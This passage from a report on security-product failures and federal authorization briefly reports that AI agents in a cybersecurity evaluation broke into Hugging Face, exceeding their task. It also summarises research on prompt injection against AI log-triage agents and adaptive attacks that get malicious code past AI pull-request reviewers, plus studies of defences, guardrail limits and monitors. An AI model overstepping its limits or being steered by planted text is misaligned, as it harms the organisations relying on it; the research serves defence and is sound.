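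The record therefore supports a narrower form of the inference. Reading a vendor's paperwork and testing the current version would have missed most of these failures. Buyers would have caught more by asking how the product behaves after purchase, specifically whether they can delay every kind of update, which passwords the product can reach, and whether it needs open access to the internet. Asking these questions takes hours rather than months.

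Vetting after purchase would have helped too. Aqua, Checkmarx and LiteLLM each had an early warning but left a credential working, for 18, 30 and 136 days respectively, before an attacker used it to do more damage. Aqua's warning was public, so a user of its Trivy scanner who read it on 1 March had 18 days to ask whether every credential had been revoked, or to move the scanner to where it couldn't reach passwords.

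### How far eight cases can be trusted

These eight failures give no failure rate, because nobody knows how many security products ran without trouble in the same years. They are also well known because they were dramatic, as poisoned updates are, while ordinary faults get less attention. LiteLLM's incident log helps correct for this because it covers one vendor's small incidents as well as its large ones. Between January and September 2026, the company wrote up 11 faults that involved no attacker, from broken web pages to an outage in which a customer's servers ran out of memory dozens of times. At least six of them came from a recent change to the software. That fits the emphasis on updates in the eight cases, but the typical bad update in the log was a mistake that one customer noticed and the next version fixed.

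Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found a third party involved in 30% of breaches, up from 15% a year earlier. SecurityScorecard, which sells vendor ratings, put the share at about 35% for 2024. Both categories are broad, and Verizon's includes flaws in software the victim bought, so neither figure measures the share of breaches caused by security products.

In the same Verizon edition, attackers got in through a software flaw in 20% of breaches, and 22% of those flaws were in VPNs and other devices at the edge of a network, many of them firewalls and remote-access gateways bought for protection. Flaws in edge devices therefore account for roughly 4% of all breaches. Most of these flaws shipped with the product, as Kaseya's did, and the remedy was a fast patch. A buyer who learned only from SolarWinds and Trivy might delay every update and make this more common problem worse.

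The vendors themselves wrote much of the 2026 record, usually within weeks of the incidents. Jensen and Wang concede that some claims in LiteLLM's first status updates were wrong, and later findings may change other details.

The largest gap in the case record is that it omits the products' successes, such as the attacks Falcon stopped and the flaws Trivy found that its users then fixed. The record can help a buyer decide how to install a security product, but it cannot show whether the buyer would have been safer without one.

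## AI security agents under hostile input: experiments and disclosed flaws

In most of the failures above, attackers had to break into a vendor or find a flaw in its code. With an AI security agent, they may only need to write something the agent will read, and its job is to read what attackers write, including server logs, suspicious emails, malware and proposed code changes.

Any AI that reads outside text is open to prompt injection. An office assistant encounters planted instructions only if somebody gets them into a document or an inbox, but a security agent can receive them through the company's own logs. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the name of the visitor's browser, and the visitor controls both. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single request can therefore carry both an attack and an instruction to treat the attack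 as harmless.

People who build AI scanners have to plan for hostile input. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that uses a language model to audit the add-on tools of AI agents. It is designed to treat everything it audits as untrusted, since a malicious tool could otherwise hijack the inspection.

### Instructions hidden in security logs

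For each test, Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which showed attacks such as password guessing. They added hidden text to every malicious entry and gave the entries to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

An order to ignore earlier instructions never got the model to label an attack harmless. When the model had no defence, text that pretended to come from the security team worked on 68% of attacks, and text that imitated the log's own formatting spoiled 96% of summaries. The spoiled summaries almost always left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it harmless, so a monitor that looked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of them.

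Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences. One told the model that log fields were untrusted data, another added a filter for suspicious phrases, and the third kept the warning but restricted the model to a few fixed answers. The third defence cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, but that average includes kinds of hidden text that almost never work, which a real attacker would soon drop. The last three columns below give the success rate of whichever hidden text worked best on each job.

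| Defence | Average, all attacks | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Warning about untrusted data | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Warning and filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Warning and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

An attacker who picked the best text for each job would beat the fixed-answer defence about 30% of the time, compared with 12% on average, and the filter about 26% of the time. The fixed answers look strongest on average but may not be in practice, although the gap between 30% and 26% is too small to settle it.

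Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, old model on synthetic logs and did not repeat the test on a newer one. They also gave the model no tools, whereas a working triage agent searches for more evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a test environment in which an agent starts from one alert and searches a live log system. (SOC stands for security operations centre, the team that handles alerts.) Searching could show that the planted text is false, but it could also bring in more text from the same attacker. Pandey and Bhujang expect agents with tools to be more exposed.

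Summaries were the weakest point in this experiment, and summarising needs only the lowest level of privilege. Limiting an agent to reading and reporting prevents it from disabling accounts, but an attacker may still be able to make it falsely reassure the analyst.

### AI reviewers and malicious code

Developers usually propose changes to shared software as pull requests, which are sets of edits with a title and a description. AI reviewers increasingly approve or reject them. An attacker who gets malicious code past the reviewer has started a supply-chain compromise without stealing anything.

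In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested two products in real use: Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and CodeRabbit, a specialised review service. They took 33 flaws that 20 open-source projects had already fixed and proposed changes that undid the fixes. Stock persuasive phrases failed and sometimes raised suspicion. The researchers then submitted the changes to private copies of the projects' review set-ups and had a language model rewrite the description after each rejection. With this method, the AI reviewers accepted 32 of the 33 flaws. One description contained a bogus mathematical proof of safety, and the reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security. An attacker can rehearse in the same way as often as he likes and show the project's real reviewer only the final version.

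Hiding the title and description from the reviewer restored detection in every affected case. This defence is easy to apply, but it also hides what an honest developer was trying to do.

The products in that study ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and newer models have done much better against the same attack. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated it in October on 159 other flaws. The attack succeeded on 13 of them (8.2%) against Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and on two (1.3%) against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement may come from the set-up, since Gong and colleagues wrote their own review instructions and allowed five rounds instead of the original study's ten.

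Resistance to hostile input depends heavily on the model. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on 1,062 malicious pull requests, each with one of 15 cover stories. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rejected roughly 70% or more under every story. Weaker models fell below 40% when the description claimed that somebody had already approved the change. Such claims, which the reviewers could not check, worked best. Of the changes that got past GLM-5 with a false claim of approval, it had rejected over 80% when the same code came with a different story. The benchmark's rejection rates are lower than an ordinary sample would give, because the researchers kept only changes that had fooled at least one of two small models.

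All these attacks changed only the words around the code. Gong and colleagues also let the attacker change the code in response to the reviewer's objections. In one test, the reviewer rejected a file server because visitors could reach files outside the intended folder. The attacking agent repaired the check the reviewer criticised, and the reviewer approved the code, but links inside the folder still led to files outside it.

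This attack got 33 of the 159 flaws (20.8%) past Sonnet 5 and 25 (15.7%) past GPT-5.5. When the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer, the rate against Sonnet 5 rose to 44%. The reviewer's explanations helped the attacker, who succeeded 11.9% of the time when told only that the change had failed. The run against Sonnet 5 cost $421 in model fees, or about $13 per approved flaw. The attacker started with a working exploit for each flaw, which many real attackers would have to write first.

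The researchers then replayed the 33 successful attacks against better-defended reviewers, again letting the attacker adapt for five rounds.

| Reviewer | Attacks caught, of 33 | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, ordinary instructions | 0 | $12 |
| Fable 5.1, ordinary instructions | 18 | $96 |
| Sonnet 5 with an automatic code scanner | 20 | $50 |
| Sonnet 5, rereading the whole change each round | 22 | $53 |
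| Sonnet 5, checking for the root cause | 23 | $52 |
| Sonnet 5, supplied with the working exploit | 29 | $73 |

The top row shows zero because these are the attacks that Sonnet 5 had approved. Fable 5.1, a stronger Anthropic model, still let 15 through, so its failure rate on the full set would be at least 9%. Sonnet 5 with better instructions caught more attacks than Fable 5.1 did, and cost less. Gong and colleagues did not test Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

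*The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper that favours replacing human reviewers with AI, recommends requiring several independent agents to agree before a change is accepted. The replay gives that idea some support. The four defences that need no ready-made exploit together caught 30 of the 33 attacks for about $250, but no attacker was adapting to all four at once, so 30 is probably optimistic. All the reviewers approved the genuine repairs of the same flaws, which is an encouraging sign about false alarms, but nobody tested them on a month of ordinary changes. *The End of Code Review* also concedes that no defence fully solves prompt injection against AI reviewers.

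### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Vendors often answer worries about prompt injection by citing an attack success rate near zero, but such figures usually come from replaying a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported rates near zero. When the attacker could revise a text after seeing how it did and try again, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

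The defences covered the main approaches available. Two of them, which mark out the trusted text or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks but over 95% of adapted ones. A model trained to resist injection let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Filters that flag suspicious input before it reaches the model did little better. Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, failed more than 90% of the time, and the best of the four filters failed 71%. The team also ran a competition in which over 500 human attackers together beat every defence they faced. Automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of those tests.

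An attacker facing a real triage agent has a harder job than Nasr and colleagues had. They put no tight limit on computing power, and their search against the filters could see each filter's confidence score. An intruder sending traffic to a hospital sees neither the score nor, usually, the verdict. But one of the defences, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions, failed 76% of the time even against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time against one who knew about it. An attacker can also buy the product and practise on a private copy, much as Alexopoulos and colleagues did.

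The underlying models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are more than a year old, and today's models might resist some of these texts unaided. As Nasr and colleagues say, filters are still useful because they stop careless attackers. Their study is mainly a reason to distrust vendor figures based on old attacks that other people devised.

### The NIST proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that decide what an AI system will accept or produce. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

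In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) assumes that attacks arrive as text prompts, that a policy classifies every prompt as acceptable or forbidden, and that guardrails work by computation. One theorem covers an ideal system with unlimited prompt length and computing power. Another covers real systems, which limit prompt length, and assumes that there are far fewer rules than possible hostile prompts.

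The argument adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. There are endless hostile prompts but only finitely many short programs, so infinitely many hostile prompts can't be generated by any short program. If a guardrail could verify this for even one prompt, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found a proof for such a prompt, then print the prompt. That program would contradict the proof it had found. So there are truths about hostile prompts that the guardrail can never verify.

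Those truths concern how hard a prompt is to generate. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but he gives little argument for why a filter that cannot verify such a truth would let the prompt through. His conclusion can only apply to filters that let acceptable prompts pass, because a filter that blocks everything stops every hostile prompt.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce any text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a given text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases but not for a ban on code that would do harm when run, and any filter enforcing that ban must misjudge infinitely many texts. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a related result for defences wrapped around a model, which cannot remove every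 failure if they treat similar inputs similarly and preserve the model's usefulness.

Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on how often a filter fails in ordinary use, so a filter with infinitely many errors may still fail rarely. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding the prompts. The proofs therefore rule out any vendor's promise of complete protection, but the measured success rates are more useful for judging a particular product. NIST advises continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and planning to limit the damage and recover when an attack gets through.

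Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees every action a program takes and can stop each one. No filter can guarantee that an agent will never obey a malicious instruction, but a monitor can guarantee that the agent will never switch off logging, provided that the monitor sits outside the agent and every command has to pass through it.

### Flaws in products on sale

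Disclosed flaws in real products tend to involve modest privileges. In the weakness that Alexopoulos and colleagues reported, the AI reviewer influenced projects through its opinions. The open-source project strapi, for example, had set up Claude Code to post its review as comments on the pull request, and the risk was that someone would merge code because of that review. CodeRabbit acknowledged the report and was still discussing it internally when the researchers wrote their paper, and strapi's security team sent constructive feedback. Neither response is a fix, but projects can themselves hide pull request descriptions from the reviewer.

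Microsoft has patched EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that exposed data the assistant could read on a user's behalf. A triage agent that opens employees' mail has similar access and receives more hostile email.

Lotfi, Karim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Securing Agentic AI* that the postmark-mcp package, which let AI agents send email, behaved properly for fifteen releases. After customers had adopted it, someone added a line that copied every outgoing message to an attacker. The package reached hundreds of organisations before its removal. A buyer who tested any of the first fifteen releases would have found nothing wrong.

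An agent can also exceed its task without an outside attacker. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, according to the evaluation group METR.

### What a test before purchase can show

A buyer can find known weaknesses quickly. Tencent's open-source scanner includes more than 1,400 rules for known flaws in AI software and a library of methods for getting past a model's safeguards. A product that fails these tests is vulnerable to attacks anyone can download, but a pass is much weaker evidence of security. If 100 test attacks all fail, the buyer can be 95% confident that attacks of the same kind succeed less than about 3% of the time. That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of attack, which Nasr and colleagues' attackers used to beat defences with similar records.

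The test also has to use the product itself. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that the blunt order to ignore instructions would work on 92% of undefended log entries, but it worked on none with the real model. A vendor's results from a simulator or a different model may be just as far off in either direction.

Tests of an agent's privileges give firmer results than tests of its filters. A buyer can use the agent's own credentials to try to delete a log or disable an administrator's account, and see whether the system refuses. If it refuses, no planted text can make the agent take that action with those credentials. No filter can offer the same assurance against new attacks.

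However, such a test covers one action at a time, and Lotfi and colleagues point out that a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. An agent allowed to isolate one infected laptop could also isolate 400 in an hour, which would disrupt a hospital. The buyer therefore has to test limits on totals and rates too. These are harder to set, because a real outbreak might justify isolating 400 laptops.

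A test result may not hold after the model changes. The attack that got 32 of 33 flaws past the products of early 2026 mostly failed against Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, so an old result can make a product look far worse than it is. An update can also make a product worse, and the vendor may change the model without telling anyone. Amer and colleagues suggest that requirements set a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated attacker, instead of demanding that a system never do something. A buyer who sets such a requirement before purchase can repeat the test after each update and compare the results.

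## Government authorization and its fast tracks

A buyer who cannot run tests like these may look for a product that a stricter buyer has already approved. In the United States that usually means the federal government, which has formal procedures for approving the software it runs and publishes a list of approved cloud services. Since 2025 officials have been shortening those procedures, partly to get AI into agencies sooner.

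### The steps to an approval

Federal law makes the head of each agency accountable for the security of its systems. In practice, a senior official signs an authorization to operate at the end of a NIST-designed process called the Risk Management Framework. The process uses controls, which are individual security requirements such as encrypting stored data or closing the accounts of people who leave. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows an imaginary military programme manager through the process.

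| Step | What happens | What tends to slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The programme finds an authorizing official and learns what that official wants | No directory of officials exists, and their requirements often sit behind restricted portals |
| Categorize | The programme rates how sensitive the data are | Officials read the same guidance differently |
| Select controls | The programme picks from NIST's catalogue of more than 1,000 | Several hundred usually apply, and officials rarely publish the ones they care about |
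| Implement | The contractor puts the controls in place and uploads evidence | Much of the evidence is static documents that go out of date |
| Assess | An assessor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks the configuration | Few assessors know the technology, least of all AI |
| Authorize | The official accepts the risk, usually for one to three years | One official may have hundreds of systems and a handful of staff |
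| Monitor | The agency tracks changes and new flaws | The same few staff have to do it |

Contractors may carry out the assessment, but only a government official may accept the risk. The official approves a particular system for particular users and a particular purpose, so the same product needs a new authorization when another unit uses it for something else. This rule is tedious for drone makers, but it suits AI security agents fairly well because an agent that only reads logs in one command might be able to disable accounts in another.

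Cloud services go through a shared version of authorization, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the GSA runs. An AI security agent hosted on its vendor's servers is a cloud service, so most federal buyers would need it to have this approval. In the traditional process, the vendor writes a security plan and hires an accredited assessor, who tests the service and reports its weaknesses. The vendor then lists the weaknesses it has not fixed, with planned dates for fixing them. An agency that wants the service acts as its sponsor, reviews these documents and authorizes the service. FedRAMP staff then review the assessor's work and list the service on a public marketplace. Other agencies can reuse the evidence when they issue their own authorizations.

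### Time and money

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, collected cost estimates for FedRAMP approvals between 2020 and 2022. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that agencies estimated the cost of sponsoring one service at $12,000 to $706,000, while vendors estimated their own costs at $300,000 to $3.7 million. The estimates vary partly because respondents counted different things. One vendor's $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while a small business's $3 million included staff, contractors and rebuilding its systems. The $3 million estimate is probably the better guide for a start-up, and it exceeds the value of the whole Project Griffin pilot.

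FedRAMP (2025) describes itself as "operating in crisis" in late 2024. The final authorization stage took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and the programme planned to finish 50 that year. A new vendor could expect the entire process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor. In 13 years the programme had approved a little over 350 services. Changes to approved services were also delayed, and a software trade association complained in 2023 that approval of a significant change took four to 12 months.

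Carroll searched public and internal government records for comparable defence figures and found none, either for the whole process or for any one stage. The closest evidence is a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, which took up to 36 months. More than half of them lost time waiting for access to a portal. Programme managers start the clock when they sign a contract and officials start it when they receive a complete file, so each can honestly blame the other for delays. Programmes that advertise results such as "ATO in a day" had already built the automation and the relationships. Software that runs on a platform the government has already approved may inherit more than 80% of its controls from that platform.

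Authorizing officials have good reason to be slow, because they have to answer for approving a system that attackers later break into, while until recently nobody had to answer for delays. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believes civilians died while software fixes waited for approval, though that is one person's belief about one episode. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 tries to correct this incentive with deadlines, appeals and written reasons for delay.

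Delay also weakens security because a strict but slow process can lead to lenient approvals. Programmes that cannot get an official's attention go "authorizing official shopping", looking for anyone with time to spare, and their informal networks lead them towards officials who ask for less.

### Microsoft's government cloud

The best-documented approval under pressure, that of Microsoft's GCC High, took place under the slow process. GCC High is a set of cloud office services for sensitive government data, and ProPublica reported in March 2026 on how it got through FedRAMP. The Justice Department deployed it in early 2020, after reviews by Microsoft's outside assessor and the department's own staff. FedRAMP began its review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data is encrypted and decrypted as it moves between servers, starting with the email service as a trial. According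 to a former reviewer, they never got beyond email.

In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director ended the review, on which his staff had spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft it would have to start again. At a meeting that December the Justice Department's chief information officer, who had approved the product for her own department, sided with Microsoft. Pentagon officials also called, because defence contractors were already using GCC High and worried that they were breaking the rules. A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team examined only two of the many services, found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed flaws, and recorded a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

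FedRAMP approved GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks. In its summary, the team explained that refusing approval would affect agencies already using it.

Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where it could, and never received the negative assessment. John Bergin, who dealt with FedRAMP for the company, said his colleagues had drawn the diagrams badly because no standard for them existed. A former reviewer said both of Microsoft's assessors had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and the other declined to respond. The GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP had strengthened its governance since 2020 and that the program's job is to check whether vendors have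 provided enough information for agencies to use.

ProPublica worked from internal memos, emails, minutes and seven interviews, and Bergin did not dispute its account of the December meeting. Some of the harshest remarks come from anonymous reviewers who had lost the argument. The documents are good evidence of why FedRAMP authorized GCC High but weaker evidence that the product is insecure, since ProPublica describes no breach through the gaps that worried the reviewers. In 2025, however, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to service government systems, including GCC High. Justice Department rules barred foreigners from that work, and an employee said officials there learned of it from the press. Microsoft says it had told the department before 2020, and it has ended the practice.

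The trouble with GCC High began with letting agencies use it during the review. For nearly five years they could adopt it with no end date and no limit on how widely it spread. The marketplace listed it as "in process", which buyers took as a good sign, as they had with the FDA's list of antibody tests. By the time the reviewers reached a verdict, removing it would have cost more than accepting it. Provisional approval also allows use before the review is finished, but it sets an end date and restricts the product's privileges. If the buyer lets that date slip, provisional approval becomes open-ended too.

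### FedRAMP's faster reviews

In 2025 and 2026, FedRAMP shortened the last stage of its traditional process, built an automated alternative called 20x, and let vendors change approved services without asking first.

FedRAMP first shortened its final review. In December 2024 it moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and its board told reviewers to make sure agencies had the information to judge risk instead of trying to eliminate all risk. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FedRAMP approved 131 services by the traditional route, almost five times its earlier yearly average, and cut the final review to under 30 days. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) gives the GSA's estimate of about five weeks, down from over a year. Both review times start when a finished file arrives, so they leave out the months or years a vendor spends finding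 a sponsor, paying an assessor and writing the plan.

FedRAMP 20x, launched in March 2025, replaces most of the written security documentation with automated tests. Under the old rules, a vendor might describe in several paragraphs how its administrators log in, and an assessor would check the description once a year. Under 20x, the vendor has to meet Key Security Indicators, which are statements that a program can test and mark true or false, such as that every login resists phishing. The vendor writes the programs, runs them continually against its own systems and publishes the results in machine-readable form. The assessor examines whether the programs test the right things. There are 56 indicators for low-impact services and 61 for moderate ones, according to Knox Systems' *FedRAMP News in 2026* (2026). The underlying NIST controls still apply. 20x also removed the need for an agency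 sponsor, so FedRAMP can now certify a service that no agency has asked for.

The pilot's first phase drew 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that reviewers finished only 13 of them during the phase because of unexpected demand and a government shutdown. FedRAMP also counted 13 approvals by the end of September, so apparently every review it finished ended in approval. Good submissions probably got through first, which makes that approval rate less alarming. Across the pilot, FedRAMP saw approaches that ranged from very high quality to "terribly confusing".

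The second phase tested the moderate level and accepted 14 submissions from November 2025. The first approvals came on 6 March 2026, about three and a half months after the phase opened, and six more followed by 27 April. Approval was far quicker than under the old route but slower than the "few weeks" the GSA had talked about. FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors were unsure how deeply to test, and that reviews went faster when the assessor had read the code behind the vendor's checks, which implies that some had not.

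That gap matters because the vendor writes the checks it is judged by. Suppose a check confirms that everyone in the staff directory uses a strong login, but contractors are in a second directory that the check never reads. It will report "true" every day until somebody looks at the code. Continual checks can still catch what an annual audit misses. The LiteLLM key that led to October's malicious release stayed valid for 136 days after the leak, and a daily comparison of live credentials with those due for cancellation could have found it on any of those days.

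In August 2025, GSA created a FedRAMP priority lane for conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a service had to be in demand among agencies and listed on a government purchasing schedule, and its vendor had to be able to meet the 20x pilot's requirements within two months. GSA acknowledged that the lane would delay FedRAMP's other projects. An AI security agent that reads alerts without conversing with users doesn't fit the description, so the lane helps agencies buy chatbots sooner and may delay reviews of defensive tools.

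On 24 June 2026 FedRAMP finished a single set of rules for both routes, which becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027. It opened 20x to vendors generally and replaced the impact levels with certification classes, as FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* also reported. Classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels. Class D, the most sensitive, still has to use the traditional route. Class A is a new, time-limited certification for pilots, and is the closest the federal system comes to provisional approval. According to Knox, Class A limits how long the certification lasts but not what the service may touch. Knox, which presents the deadlines as urgent, has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells vendors space in an environment that FedRAMP has already approved.

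A less noticed change matters most for AI agents. Vendors used to need approval before making a significant change, but they may now just notify customers, because the White House budget office told FedRAMP to let them deploy changes "at their own pace". Approval could take up to a year, which delayed security fixes, and an official reading a change request would not have spotted the SolarWinds back door. But a vendor that replaces the model inside a triage agent has in effect delivered a different product. The 2026 rules distinguish adaptive changes from transformative ones, and an agency buying an AI agent should find out in advance which kind a new model is.

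### The Pentagon's versions

Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said in 2025 that she was "blowing up" the existing process, which she called stupid and archaic. She planned to replace it with the Software Fast Track. The Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* set a 90-day sprint from 24 April 2025 to write the requirements, the verification methods and a way of sharing results. The new process was to replace the long paper file with a software bill of materials and other supply-chain evidence, an outside assessor's check of how the vendor develops software, and AI that handles the repetitive reviewing.

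The Pentagon's Software Fast Track (SWFT) has moved slowly. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans to Release Final SWFT Framework in July* reported that officials expected to draft the framework by the end of July 2025. That December the department was still summarising companies' suggestions. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* mentions 84 redundant systems that the Pentagon had shut down, but no product that had come through the fast track. The companies warned that assessors need to be highly independent and that those with the right clearances are scarce. One official said the programme would be "outsourcing the authority". He probably meant the assessment; the law does not allow the department to outsource the decision to accept risk.

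Some of the same ideas became binding in September 2026 under Instruction 8430.01, set out in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called. Any software must have machine-readable evidence of its components, build integrity, and security to run on the department's networks. Authorizing officials must accept this standard evidence from one another's platforms, which removes the repeat assessments that Carroll's programme manager faced. Vendors must report critical or actively exploited flaws, and cloud software still needs FedRAMP approval and an authorization to operate.

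Alongside automation, the instruction keeps periodic, independent government testing that looks for ways to attack the software. This is sensible because October's malicious LiteLLM release came with genuine build provenance. However, components can apply for exceptions. The instruction also does not cover software developed with research and prototyping money until it goes into use, so it may not apply at first to some pilots of AI security agents. It is only three months old, and the Pentagon's chief information officer has to keep defining the formats for the evidence, so there are no results to judge.

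The Army's Project Gatekeeper is meant to be much faster. It opened on 23 October 2026, and companies can submit code before they have a contract. AI scans the code in an isolated environment, and the aim is to assess and accredit it in minutes instead of months. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a vendor to log in, commit its code and "get the green check mark". Officials say they have not lowered the security requirements. Their criticism of the old arrangement is fair. Some Army organisations refused to talk to a vendor without an authorization, and Chiulli said the Army had done "weird janky things" to get software onto its network. One monitored route onto the network is better than several unknown ones.

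An AI gatekeeper is itself an AI security tool, and it reads code from strangers. Gatekeeper's officials promise vendors immediate feedback on what to correct. Honest vendors need this feedback, but it would also help an attacker posing as a vendor. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, attackers succeeded more often when they could read the AI reviewer's objections. The Army could reduce this risk by limiting repeated submissions and by having people, or a second system that gives no feedback, examine the code before anyone installs it. By early December, the Army had published no figures on how much bad code Gatekeeper catches.

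Even a perfect scan would cover only part of an authorization, because the official approves the software together with its users and the job it does. For an AI agent, the code may be the less important part, because the model often runs elsewhere and the Army issues the credentials that determine what the agent can do.

### Who controls the model

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic while it was admitting new vendors. The dispute began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

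In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

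The appeals court's reasoning depends only on the supplier's ability to change what the model does, not on a flaw in Claude or misconduct by Anthropic. Nearly every company that hosts a model or ships updates to one has that ability. The government presumably worried more about Anthropic because the company had already named uses it opposed, but a buyer cannot sort vendors by their opinions, because opinions and owners change. NSPM-11 applies the same reasoning to every company that sells AI to the military and intelligence agencies by demanding that no company be able to degrade or modify an AI system.

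This policy is in tension with FedRAMP, which has just given vendors more freedom to change their services. An AI security agent sold to the Pentagon as a cloud service needs FedRAMP approval under rules that let its vendor update it at will, but it may also need a contract that forbids the vendor to change it without permission. Both policies address real dangers, because vendors need the update channel to repair an agent, but a vendor or an intruder could also use it to damage the agent.

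A buyer can escape the vendor's control by running a fixed copy of a model on its own machines, but then it has to find and install every fix itself. As a compromise, the vendor can publish new versions and the buyer can decide when to switch, with an agreed exception for emergencies. The case also shows that a defence contractor could lose an agent it bought from a company in good standing if the government excludes the model the agent runs on. Products that let customers choose the model, as CrowdStrike's does for agents that customers build, would be easier to keep using.

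### Whether faster has meant weaker

A review's duration is a poor measure of its depth. FedRAMP spent 480 hours on GCC High over the three and a half years to October 2023, or less than three hours a week. Much of the time reviews used to take was spent waiting for documents, meetings or someone's attention, and FedRAMP could cut much of that waiting without checking any less.

It also removed some checking. White House guidance in 2024 said FedRAMP must be an expert programme that could validate vendors' claims. The GSA now says the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", which leaves that judgement to agencies. Many agencies lack the staff for it, and the assessors whose reports they read work for the vendors. FedRAMP is down to about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, the lowest in a decade, and former employees told ProPublica that it had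 become a rubber stamp. Under the old arrangement, someone the vendor did not pay might at least refuse to sign, although in the case of GCC High the refusal did not last.

More of the burden now falls on monitoring after approval, where agencies have been weak. GAO found that agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of the eight cloud systems it reviewed, and that they did not always read the reports their vendors sent. GAO did not intend the four agencies it chose to represent the rest, but they had established cloud services. Machine-readable evidence should help, since software can process reports that employees don't have time to read, but someone still has to act when an indicator turns false.

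I think the fast tracks have probably improved the evidence about a service's configuration, which is fresher and harder to fake than a written description, but have weakened the government's role as a second reviewer. Nobody has shown the net effect on security, and breach counts would take years to reveal it. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious breach is 2% for services approved the old way and 4% for those approved quickly. FedRAMP approved 144 services across both routes in fiscal 2025. That many services would have about three serious breaches a year at the lower rate and about six at the higher, and one year's count would not be enough to distinguish between the rates.

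A second review would give an answer sooner. FedRAMP could draw 30 of the quick approvals at random, mix them with older ones, and have reviewers examine them all in depth without knowing which are which. If none of the 30 had a disqualifying problem, the true share of quick approvals with one would probably be below 10%. It would also help to know what share of submissions FedRAMP refuses and how many serious flaws its staff find after an assessor has passed a service. For defence, the 2026 act requires reports to Congress twice a year on approvals and denials. Those should finally show how long the process takes, but Congress did not ask what happened to the approved systems afterwards.

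### Whether anyone tests how an agent behaves

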